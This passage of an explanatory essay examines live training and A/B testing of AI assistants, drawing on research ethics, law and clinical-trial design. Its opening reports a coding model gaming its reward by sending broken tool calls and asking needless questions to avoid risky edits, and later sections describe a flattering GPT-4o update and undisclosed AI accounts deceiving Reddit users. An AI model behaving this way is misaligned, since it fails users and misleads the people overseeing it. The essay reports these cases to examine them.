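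The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking another question never scored worse than making a risky edit. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not changed the reward. Tab's reward is similar by design, with zero for showing no suggestion. That suits an autocomplete tool, which should often stay silent, but not an agent that a user has asked to fix a bug.

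Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but they think it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

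The Cursor engineers' own examples give this claim limited support. In both cases, cheating raised the reward because the reward did not capture what users wanted. The engineers don't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls, and they caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits. Such monitoring doesn't need live users. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, they noticed that the model had begun to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool but the terminal, and they added rewards to correct such habits.

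Real users notice faults that nobody thought to test for, but they can expose only what they see and dislike. A programmer will notice an assistant that keeps asking questions, but may miss a security flaw in code that runs correctly. Users may even reward a fault, as some did when OpenAI tested an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. The measures of success can also miss the same faults as the reward. If a model makes only easy edits, a larger share of them will survive, so part of that 2.28% could come from caution if Cursor counts surviving edits as a share of those Composer makes. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against this, since users who wanted an edit and got a question would probably have complained.

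### What each release asks of users

If nobody can simulate users well, tests cannot establish how users will react to a new checkpoint, so everyone who receives one is using a model whose effect on people is still unknown. In the cycle Jackson and colleagues describe, a checkpoint goes straight from the test suites into live use without first being tried on a small group.

A large service would usually have enough traffic for such a trial. One percent of Tab's traffic is about 167,000 requests an hour, roughly ten times the number of independent responses needed to tell a 70% approval rate from a 68% one. Requests from the same programmer are not independent, but a common fault should still show up within hours. The greater drawback is slower learning. Only people using the new checkpoint produce the on-policy data that Cursor wants, so if they are 1% of users, collecting each large batch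 takes far longer. A developer who wants to learn faster has to give each unproven model to more people.

RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source version of Cursor's method, places the trial after training. The model first learns from whether users accept or reject its suggestions. The developer then runs an A/B test and deploys the updated model more widely only if the acceptance rate has risen. This protects most users, but those who take part in the training still get each update as soon as it is made.

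Bad checkpoints may also take longer to detect. Composer's users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. The feedback will then be clearer, because the user judges finished work, but many more people could start long tasks on a faulty checkpoint before the first complaint arrives.

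Other developers have also published gains, though it is not always clear how much of them came from live learning. GitHub's *The road to better completions* credits developers' feedback for improvements to the model that completes code in GitHub Copilot. Users accept its suggestions at a 12% higher rate, and the number of suggested characters that they accept and keep is up by 20%. For a related feature that suggests the next edit, GitHub uses a large reasoning model in place of users during reinforcement learning. This grader scores each suggestion against written criteria, which GitHub's engineers keep revising as they study the output. The model being trained can learn that a suggestion is bad without any user receiving it, but it can learn only what the grader recognizes.

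A higher benchmark score does not guarantee a better experience for users. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unfinished coding model from Cognition scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a public benchmark, but overthought problems and checked its own work excessively. The model would score worse for this in an A/B test that tracked how often users gave up waiting.

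Figures like Cursor's and GitHub's compare a newer model with an older one. They leave out what users lost in between, for example when Composer sent a broken tool call instead of attempting their task. Cursor has not reported how often an update turns out worse than the last, or how many people it affects. It could measure this without much difficulty by keeping a small random group of users on the previous checkpoint after each release and comparing their results with everyone else's. Meyer argues that a company sometimes has a duty to publish such results, especially if it ran the test without consent and decides not to act on what it found.

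## The case that randomizing answers is research on people

The duty to publish results, which Meyer sometimes places on companies, comes from research ethics. Some lawyers and ethicists would hold companies to the rest of research ethics too. They think anyone who randomly assigns people to different treatments to learn from them is doing research on them, whether at a university or a software company. They therefore think users should be able to consent or refuse, the risk to users should be minimal, and someone outside the project should review the experiment first. The law professor James Grimmelmann argued for this position in a 2015 article. AcaWiki's summary of the article, *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, compares social networks that manipulate people's surroundings to test their reactions to academics who run similar experiments.

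Supporters of this view can reply to Meyer's A/B illusion that people who ask an assistant for help assume they are getting the best answer it can give. If the developer instead picks an answer in order to learn from it, the user unknowingly takes a risk for other people's benefit. A developer who launches an untested change at least believes it will help the people who receive it. This reply is strongest when another response looks better than the one chosen, which is when Meyer's coin toss is hardest to justify.

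### What US law counts as research

The Common Rule is the US government's policy for protecting people who take part in research. UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* gives the rule's current definition of research as a "systematic investigation" designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Under the rule, a human subject is a living person whom an investigator learns about through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. An A/B test of an assistant fits much of these definitions, since the developer intervenes by choosing the answer and then studies the user's reaction.

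Most company tests still fall outside the rule. According to the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, it covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and a company testing its own product with its own money usually has no such tie. The phrase "generalizable knowledge" also excludes tests meant only to find out whether answer A or answer B suits the developer's own users, though a developer who wants to know whether warnings make people more careful is seeking such knowledge. One test can serve both aims, so its status may depend on what the developer intended.

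Covered research needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants. Researchers normally also need informed consent, but the board can waive it if the study carries no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination, and many tests of an assistant's tone or length would probably meet that standard. The main effect of treating A/B tests as research would therefore be that a board, rather than the developer, decided when consent was unnecessary. Users would not have to complete a consent form before every answer.

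### Facebook's news feed

In July 2014, the editor-in-chief of *PNAS* warned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out in a study the journal had published a month earlier (Verma, 2014, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*). Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University had tested whether emotions spread through a social network. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, Facebook left out each post of the targeted kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, based on the user's ID number. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

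People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, and slightly more negative ones. The other group showed the reverse. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so the drop was roughly one positive word for every five people. Effects this small suggest that most users came to no harm, but they are averages, and Facebook could select anyone who used the site in English, including people with depression.

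The three researchers counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's review board decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Retraction Watch quotes the paper's editor, Susan Fiske, who presumed that the data already existed when the researchers went to the board, but the paper credits all three with designing the research. Grimmelmann called this sort of arrangement "IRB laundering" (quoted in Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*) and argued that university researchers can't escape their obligations by working through a private company. Verma accepted that Facebook itself had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Facebook apologized and revised its internal review, according to *ChatGPT used by mental health technology application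 in an AI experiment* (2023), a report on the next case.

### Koko's support messages

Koko is a nonprofit service where people in distress receive short, anonymous messages of support from other users. In October 2022, it let the writers draft these messages with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject the drafts. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the trial covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times had halved. He said Koko had withdrawn the feature because it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped.

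Critics read this as an admission that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that the "people" in the tweet were Koko's own team, and that users knew about the AI from the sign-up process and a label on each message. The label mentioned "Koko Bot" without explaining what that was. Morris also argued that the trial would be exempt from consent rules because Koko did not plan to publish the results. According to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023), Morris also said consent was unnecessary because users had signed the standard user agreement. Few people seemed sure of the law. Edwards and Gizmodo both first reported that experiments without informed consent were illegal, and both later corrected this.

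Koko's trial is weak evidence against randomization, because the writers chose when to use GPT-3. The higher ratings are also hard to interpret, since the writers may have used GPT-3 for the easier messages. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone who uses technology outside the standard of care should be extremely cautious and disclose more than seems necessary, especially to people seeking mental health support. His advice would apply equally if Koko had launched the feature permanently without studying it.

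### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Their 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without revealing that a language model had written them. Some comments drew on a profile of the recipient that another model had inferred from their earlier posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, reports that members objected because they had not consented, the forum banned undisclosed automation, and some of the accounts had posed as professionals or as survivors of trauma. After protests from users, moderators and Reddit, the researchers abandoned the study and removed their preprint.

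Unlike Koko's trial, this one had gone before a university ethics committee, which advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the forum's rules. The advice was not binding. *How Far Did They Go?* also questions whether individual consent is enough, because undisclosed AI can harm the people it addresses and also damage a community's trust. It suggests that researchers consult communities beforehand. A private chat with an assistant has no community to consult, but a developer who tested false identities or secret profiling there would face the same objections to deception.

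### Forty lines in Claude Code

AI assistants drew the same criticism in March 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it describes its intended changes and waits for the programmer's approval. On 13 March, a paying user complained in the post *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* (ramoz, 2026) that an undisclosed A/B test had cut these plans to 40 lines. The user argued that hidden tests on core workflows harm professionals, and asked for transparency, more control over settings and a way to opt out.

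The engineer who ran the test replied on the forum Hacker News, explained the hypothesis behind the shorter plans, and said that a few thousand users had that variant. The engineer then ended the test. From the developer's side, this is roughly how a live experiment should go, since few people saw the change and the developer didn't have to guess how all users would react. The user's complaint is still reasonable. Programmers read a plan to catch mistakes before the agent makes them, and a shorter plan gives them less to check. If plans suddenly shrink, they can't tell whether the cause is their own instructions, a new model or a test, and they may waste hours trying to find out. Anthropic could have prevented that with a one-line notice, even without asking for consent.

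The Common Rule would do little to protect this user, because the test had no evident tie to the federal government and concerned one feature of one product.

### The law in December 2026

A 2002 Maryland law applies the federal Common Rule to all research in the state, whoever pays for it, and lets the Maryland Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful studies. The provision is still in the 2026 code, according to Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-2002*. MediaPost reports that in 2014, Grimmelmann and a fellow law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, sent the Attorney General a letter accusing Facebook and OkCupid of breaking this law. OkCupid had misled some users about how compatible they were with potential dates. Douglas Gansler, the Attorney General at the time, wanted to ask the companies whether they had given users enough notice, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook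 Consumer Studies*.

The Maryland law also has a large gap, because it takes its definition of research from the federal regulations and so requires an aim of generalizable knowledge (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001*). It applies more easily to a company that publishes a finding about human emotions than to one that quietly tests the same thing to increase sales. Morris relied on a rough version of this distinction, although a study can seek general knowledge without anyone planning to publish it. Meyer and other bioethicists warned in *Nature* in 2014 that misjudging such studies would drive them underground.

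The European Union has stricter rules for a narrower set of tests. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers trials of high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on the market. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to answer. In countries that allow tacit approval, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't answer in time. The trial can last six months and be extended once for six more, and the system's decisions must be reversible or able to be disregarded. Under *Article 61*, participants must be told the test's purpose, its length and how to leave before they agree to take part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalized. Police tests don't require consent if seeking it would prevent the test, provided that the test doesn't harm participants.

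These articles leave out most of what assistant developers do. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems count as high-risk in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A developer would need consent to trial a tool that ranks job applicants before launch, but not to compare two answers to the undo query in a general chatbot that is already on sale. The consent rules have applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in July.

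Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, in force. The GDPR governs what a company does with personal data, so it covers the records of an experiment more directly than the decision to show a user one answer rather than another. Consent is one legal ground for using that data. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", but users then have a right to object.

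In the United States, the DETOUR Act came closest to writing the research view into law. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced it in 2019, but Congress did not pass it. It would have stopped large online services from sorting users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without their informed consent, and would have required independent review boards and regular disclosure of tests. It would clearly have covered Facebook's study, but it is less clear whether it would have covered a comparison of two coding models.

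### Consent in the terms of service

Under the GDPR, valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. When a user accepts a long agreement to open an account, that consent is hardly specific or informed, and it is not very free if the only alternative is to go without the service. According to Grimmelmann, Facebook did not even warn users in its agreement that they might become test subjects. That agreement would fail to meet nearly every requirement of Article 61.

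Consent sometimes comes from someone other than the person being tested. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of AI sales agents, website owners gave written consent, while visitors had only a privacy notice and a consent banner. Employers who buy an assistant for their staff could put employees in the same position.

Terms of service can still give users notice, and notice may be enough for a harmless test. A review board could waive consent for a comparison of two ways to format a list, and a line in the terms would then give users more notice than the waiver requires. The same line would not justify Koko's trial, where the people affected were in distress and could have been seriously harmed.

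### Does telling users spoil the result?

*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) cites the sociologist Chris Bail's warning that people who know they are talking to a language model may react to the idea of AI instead of to the conversation. The paper still favours clear consent and would require an ethics committee's approval for any deception.

Researchers can get consent without telling participants everything about a study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants in four experiments gave informed consent and then argued with a partner without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) went further and let participants believe that a simulated Reddit page was live. They had agreed to take part in a study but did not know its hypotheses. Such methods would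 have spared the Zurich researchers much of the criticism, but the setting would have been less natural.

An assistant's users already know that they are talking to AI, so their developer has an easier task. Both groups see the same standing notice that the company compares versions, so any wariness it causes should largely cancel out in the comparison. Telling users which version they have is riskier, because people who know that theirs is new may look harder for faults, but the developer can wait to tell them until the test is over. If the finished product will include a disclosure, the test should include it too. The agents in *Selling in the Wild* identified themselves as AI from the greeting onwards, even though earlier work had found that early disclosure reduces purchases, so the measured sales are what a company could expect from an agent that discloses that it is AI.

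### Review boards and opt-outs

A company that updates its model several times a day cannot have every release reviewed. The 30 days that Article 60 gives an authority would span 144 of Cursor's five-hour cycles. The review system is under strain even for traditional studies. John Noble, a retired researcher quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, described it as a 1970s model showing "signs of wear and unwieldiness". A board could instead approve a programme of tests once, setting what the developer may vary, how many users may be involved, who must be left out and which results must stop the test. The developer would return to the board only with proposals that went beyond those limits. This would suit changes in the length or tone of answers, but it would work less well for a new checkpoint from live training, which may differ from the last one in ways that nobody listed.

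Who sits on the board matters as much as its speed. An internal board knows the product and can answer within hours, but its members work for the company whose tests they judge. After the criticism of 2023, Koko considered plans for a third-party process to review product changes, which Morris described in *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Reviewing changes is better than reviewing only experiments, because if only randomized tests need approval, a company in a hurry can avoid the board by giving the new version to everyone. A board that reviewed any risky change would remove that incentive. It would have reviewed Koko's feature whether or not Koko meant to measure the results, and it could have skipped most low-risk tests, such as comparisons of button colours.

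A standing opt-out, such as the one the Claude Code user asked for, takes less effort and leaves the choice with each person. Its main drawback for the developer is that users who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 10% of users opt out, mostly professionals with settled habits. A new version raises approval by 2 percentage points among the other 90% but would lower it by 20 points among those who opted out. The test would show a gain, but a full release would reduce average approval by 0.2 points (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20). The developer could catch this by releasing the change to the opted-out users last and tracking their results separately, but that would be the kind of test those users had declined.

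An opt-out also can't keep people on the old version forever. If the model changes every few hours, opting out can only delay each checkpoint until others have used it for a day or a week. This protects people from faults that show up quickly. It doesn't help users who never learn that tests exist, and people in distress are unlikely to search a settings menu.

Asking for volunteers would best meet the research standard, and a large service has enough users to do it. Telling a 70% approval rate from a 68% one takes 16,800 users, which is 1.7% of a service with a million. Volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic and more skilled than average, so their opinion of a new version may not hold for beginners. A developer could let volunteers try each version first and then run a smaller random test among everyone who has not opted out.

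## What clinical trials teach about randomizing fairly

Consent alone doesn't make a test fair. Developers could be wrong to offer a version of an assistant they know is worse, even if volunteers agree to try it. Doctors have long argued about this problem, because they owe each patient the best known treatment, while a randomized trial assigns treatment by chance. The usual defence of such trials is equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which option is better for the people who receive it.

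### Whose uncertainty counts

Charles Fried, who introduced the idea of equipoise, defined it as the individual investigator's uncertainty about which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, calls this theoretical equipoise and considers it too fragile to be useful. If a doctor must think treatments A and B are exactly equally promising, a hunch can prevent a trial from starting, and the first pair of results can end it.

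Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, depends on uncertainty in the expert community as a whole. If half of all specialists are sure that treatment A is better and half are sure that B is, a trial is ethical even though no individual specialist is uncertain, provided the trial is good enough that its result should settle the dispute. Investigators may prefer one treatment as long as they accept that competent colleagues disagree, but they may have to tell patients about a strong preference. They must stop the trial once the evidence would persuade any open-minded clinician, even if that is earlier than planned.

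London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, judges each treatment separately. A trial may include a treatment if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend it for that patient. If it would be wrong to give someone a treatment outright, it is also wrong to give them even a small chance of being randomly assigned to it.

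Some critics think that equipoise demands too much. Freedman discusses a suggestion that most people would accept a slightly worse treatment for the sake of knowledge, but doubts that enough people would, especially among the very ill. A deeper objection is that researchers are not acting as the participants' doctors and don't owe them a doctor's duties. Annette Rid and Franklin Miller take this view in a published debate, *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research*. Hey, London and colleagues reply there that no better framework exists for justifying patients' participation. Trials could rely more on consent instead, but *In the Literature* (2004) quotes Paul Miller and Charles Weijer's reply that professional duties and social standards help to set the limits of consent.

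The dispute matters for AI developers because, if equipoise rests only on a doctor's duty to a patient, it doesn't bind a software company. London instead bases it on equal regard, a principle that forbids any study, whether run by a hospital or a company, from showing less concern for some participants in order to help others or advance science.

### From Thompson to "play the winner"

Even a trial that starts in equipoise, with experts unsure which treatment is better, may give half its patients the worse one. Thompson, whose 1933 paper proposed what is now called Thompson sampling, worried about "sacrificing patients" in this way, according to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*. The remedy was adaptive randomization, in which the chance of receiving a treatment rises as its results improve.

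*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea's later history. Herbert Robbins in 1952 and Marvin Zelen in 1969 proposed "play the winner", in which the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. The rule involves no chance, so a doctor who knows the last result can predict the next treatment and may choose whom to enrol accordingly. In 1978, Wei and Durham published a randomized version that works like drawing balls from an urn, starting with one ball for each treatment. Each patient gets the treatment on a randomly drawn ball, which is then put back. After a success, another ball for the same treatment is added, and after a failure, a ball for the other treatment is added.

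### Three trials of a heart-lung machine

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, so that a newborn's failing lungs can rest. In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan believed that it saved most babies who would otherwise die. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues felt compelled to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies, so they chose the urn (*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, 1985).

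The first baby got ECMO and survived, so the urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second got conventional treatment and died, which added another ECMO ball and gave the third baby a 75% chance of ECMO. That baby and the next seven all got ECMO and survived. The doctors were to stop randomizing once they had added ten balls of one kind, which happened after the tenth baby. Two more babies then got ECMO and survived.

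In the end, eleven babies received ECMO and one received conventional treatment. After the first two babies, the chance that the next eight would all be assigned to ECMO, if each survived, was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11, or about 27%, so such an uneven split was not a rare outcome. Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the third baby's chance of conventional treatment would have been 37.5% instead of 25%.

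The trial persuaded few sceptics. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that the only baby on conventional treatment was also the sickest in the study. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition survived on a modified form of conventional care. The case for ECMO therefore depended on the Michigan doctors' belief that babies like theirs usually died without it, a belief the trial had hardly tested.

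Under the urn rule, a baby also counted as a success once its lungs had recovered, which meant 24 hours without a breathing tube. Three of the eleven babies who survived ECMO died later, one after a brain haemorrhage during treatment. Adaptive rules need quick results, so they can easily miss harm that takes months to appear.

Ware and colleagues ran a second trial at two Harvard hospitals in Boston, where 11 of 13 babies with the severe form of the condition had died in 1982 and 1983. They randomized babies equally between the two treatments until four had died on one of them, then gave every new baby the other. In the randomized phase, four of the ten babies on conventional care died and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

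Of the babies who received conventional care, 60% survived, compared with 15% in the hospitals' own records. Ware notes that chance could explain the gap in such small groups, but the gap still shows the risk of replacing a control group with old records. Deciding when to stop the trial was also hard. After 19 babies, the difference in survival between the two treatments narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Ware also calculated the probability that ECMO was better, starting from the assumption that it was equally likely to be better, the same or worse. The result was an 89% probability that it was better and a 1% probability that it was worse.

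Ware thought this made further randomization hard to defend. Some colleagues disagreed, because the last 20 babies had no comparison group treated at the same time. The statistician Donald Berry raised the opposite objection in a comment published with Ware's article. He argued that the evidence was already ample before the trial began and that giving any baby conventional care was unethical.

Clinicians remained divided, and British researchers ran a much larger trial from 1993 to 1995. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports on 185 babies from 55 hospitals. Doctors either referred a baby to a specialist centre for ECMO or continued conventional care.

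| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Harvard, randomized stage | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Harvard, second stage | 1 of 20 | no babies |
| Britain, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

If babies in the British conventional group had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 30 would have died instead of 54. The 24 additional deaths are a rough measure of the harm from the continued uncertainty, assuming the country had enough ECMO places for all of them. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the two American trials had slowed ECMO's spread. A better first trial might have given more babies conventional care in 1985 but fewer in the years that followed.

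### Is adaptive allocation kinder?

The bioethicists Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman have argued that adaptive allocation is not kinder to patients in trials with two treatments, partly because adaptive trials usually need more patients to reach an equally reliable answer. The precision of a comparison depends mainly on its smaller group, so a trial that puts 180 patients on one treatment and 20 on the other would need nearly three times as many patients to be as precise as an equal split of 200. *Worth Adapting*, by Lee, Chen and Yin, supports the argument with simulations. With error rates held fixed, equal randomization generally needed fewer patients and left fewer of them without a response to treatment.

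Robertson and colleagues compared several methods in simulated trials where one treatment worked for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. With 200 patients, an equal split produced 60 successes on average and Thompson sampling produced 65. But in the unluckiest 2.5% of trials with Thompson sampling, at least 191 patients got the worse treatment. Thompson sampling had about a 14% risk of a split badly skewed toward the worse treatment, compared with 7% when a coin toss assigned each patient. Thompson sampling's risk fell sharply when the treatments differed more.

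Other adaptive methods avoid this risk but help fewer patients. One of them keeps the trial's statistical power fixed, minimizes expected failures, and sends this share of patients to the better treatment:

√p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁)

Here p₁ is the better treatment's success rate and p₀ is the other's. With rates of 35% and 25%, the better treatment gets 54% of patients, and the simulated trials had only about one more success per 200 patients than with an equal split. For two assistant versions with approval rates of 70% and 68%, the better version gets 50.4% of users. In a test with 16,800 users, that would move about 61 of them to the better version and gain roughly one good answer in total. Adaptive methods help more when a trial compares several treatments, because they can quickly move patients away from the worst ones.

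Changes over time cause another problem. Suppose two versions of an assistant are equally good. Users ask harder questions in the first week than in the second, so both versions have an approval rate of 50% in the first week and 70% in the second. The developer gives each version 500 users in the first week. Version A happens to look slightly better, so in the second week it gets 900 users and version B gets 100. Over both weeks, A's approval rate is 63% and B's is 53%, although they are equally good.

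Robertson and colleagues describe a simulation in which the success rate rose steadily by 24 percentage points. This caused one patient-focused method to produce a false difference in almost 25% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. Comparing patients only with others from the same period can correct this, but it often reduces statistical power. Methods that keep the groups more equal are less affected.

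Adaptive trials also favour patients who arrive late. London discusses an objection by Saxman, a critic of adaptive randomization, that early patients bear more of the risk than later ones. London replies by comparing the changing odds to a health system in which doctors gradually change their minds as evidence comes in. A patient's chance of getting a treatment is then like the chance of meeting a doctor who favours it, and everyone gets a treatment that some competent doctor would have chosen. This answers the charge that early patients get unacceptable care. They are still less likely than later patients to get the better treatment, but participants in an ordinary trial are at the same disadvantage compared with people treated after it.

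*Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* argues that these designs raise problems for participants' autonomy as well as their welfare. Robertson and colleagues point out that consent is harder to obtain because patients must understand that their odds of getting each treatment keep changing, and telling them the current odds may reveal which treatment is ahead. Ware preferred the Harvard design partly because it switched all at once. A gradual method can keep giving occasional patients what already looks like the worse treatment for a long time.

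The case for favouring the patients in a trial is stronger when the disease is rare, because most of the people who could benefit may be in the trial. With a common disease, nearly all of them are outside it, so a reliable answer matters more. Testing a popular assistant is like running a trial for a common disease, since a test with 16,800 users may decide what millions of others receive. By this reasoning, an equal split followed by a prompt decision would usually be better than gradually shifting users to the version that seems to be doing better.

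### Equipoise between two versions of an assistant

The literature on equipoise is about patients, so applying it to assistants takes judgement. Two model versions are most plausibly in equipoise when both have passed the same checks and informed people disagree about which will serve users better, perhaps because one is more accurate and the other is easier to understand.

Exploration can also satisfy clinical equipoise when one answer looks worse. If answer B to the undo query has received six thumbs-up in ten showings, a reasonable expert could still think it better than answer A, which has a 70% approval rate. After 10,000 showings at 60%, nobody could reasonably think so on approval alone. A system that still gave B to 5% of users, as epsilon-greedy does with ε = 0.1, would then break London's rule against lotteries that include an unacceptable option. Even Thompson sampling never rules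 B out completely, so the developer needs to set a threshold for dropping it.

An expert tester's doubts do not necessarily end equipoise. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 before its release, but by Freedman's definition a test could still have been ethical if equally well-informed colleagues disagreed with them. Freedman gives no moral weight to a hunch that can't persuade other experts, though examples that do persuade them could end equipoise. The doubts may also apply only to some users. Freedman allows for equipoise to end for one identifiable group before others, so a developer might have to exclude people in distress from a test that remains fair for everyone else.

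It is less clear who the experts on an AI model are. Doctors can judge a new treatment from published evidence, and they work for many hospitals. Often only the developer's staff know an unreleased model well, and they all work for a company with an interest in launching it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a consensus among doctors. A developer who wanted to rely on equipoise would need to let outside testers see the model and its results.

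### Stopping rules and monitoring boards

The ECMO trials used two kinds of stopping rule. The Michigan and Harvard doctors decided in advance on a number at which to stop. In Britain, an independent data-monitoring committee watched the results and advised the trial's steering committee to stop when ECMO's advantage became clear.

A developer could copy the Harvard rule by ending a test at, for example, the fourth confirmed case of a coding assistant deleting a user's work. The fourth case would come after about 4,000 uses on average if a version does this once in 1,000 uses, and after about 400,000 if it does so once in 100,000. The rule therefore limits the number of deletions but may take a long time to reveal a rare fault. A lower limit would allow fewer deletions but make a real improvement harder to detect. Ware calculated that the Harvard trial would have had only a 55% chance of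 detecting the expected benefit if it had stopped at three deaths, compared with 77% at four and 84% at five.

Fixed numbers can't cover harms that nobody expected, which is one reason to have a board. Ware's team thought their study was too small to need an outside board, but Ware later concluded that one might have helped with the hardest decisions. A board for an assistant would need to see complaints and harmful outcomes for each version, and be independent enough to recommend stopping a test that was going well commercially.

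Freedman also warns against using such boards to keep investigators ignorant. Doctors have a duty to find out what is relevant to a patient's treatment, so a doctor who agrees not to look at the results is still responsible for them. Similarly, handing the data to a board would not excuse a developer's engineers from following up a serious complaint.

### Bandits in a dental health trial

Some medical researchers already use bandit algorithms in clinical trials. Oralytics, for example, is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Each participant gets an electric toothbrush with sensors, and an algorithm decides whether to send a message before the morning and evening brushing times. The messages include feedback on earlier brushing, educational information and chances to win a gift for the participant or a charity. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement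 Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the algorithm as a generalized form of Thompson sampling that uses context and learns as data arrives.

The researchers introduced the algorithm in stages. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), they designed it with data from an earlier study that had recorded how 32 people brushed their teeth over 28 days without any messages. They then ran a pilot with 10 participants in spring 2023 and began the main trial with 70 that autumn. About five people joined every two weeks, so a fault at the start would have reached only a few. Each person took part for 70 days, which meant 140 decisions per participant and 9,800 in all.

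Doctors in the ECMO trials could discuss every baby, but nobody can review thousands of automated decisions as they happen. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the Oralytics team's plan for an autonomous system to monitor the algorithm during the trial. Such a system needs a fallback. If the toothbrush data stopped arriving, for example, an app could go back to sending each message with a fixed probability, or send none until someone fixed the fault. An AI assistant could similarly return all users to the baseline model.

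Limits on assignment probabilities are another safeguard. Robertson and colleagues call this clipping and recommend considering it where outcomes may drift over time. Suppose a trial like Oralytics kept the chance of sending a message between 10% and 90%. Over 140 decisions, each participant would on average get at least 14 messages and at least 14 occasions without one. The researchers could keep comparing the two, and early bad luck could not make the algorithm stop using either option. However, up to a tenth of decisions would go against the algorithm's best estimate, even late in the trial when that estimate was probably right.

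The worse choice does little harm when it is an unwanted notification about brushing. The Oralytics researchers could also decide in advance which kinds of message a participant might receive. But an assistant writes a new answer to each query, so limiting how often it uses an experimental version does not limit how bad any one of that version's answers can be.

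## The case for not exploring deliberately on users

The simplest way to protect users from bad experimental answers is never to give them one on purpose. A developer who follows this approach, called greedy choice, always acts on the current best estimate and learns from whatever results come in. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain that greedy choice spares the current user from exploration and spares a large service the extra engineering and management support that exploration requires. The main objection is that greedy choice can stop a system from learning.

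### One unlucky rating

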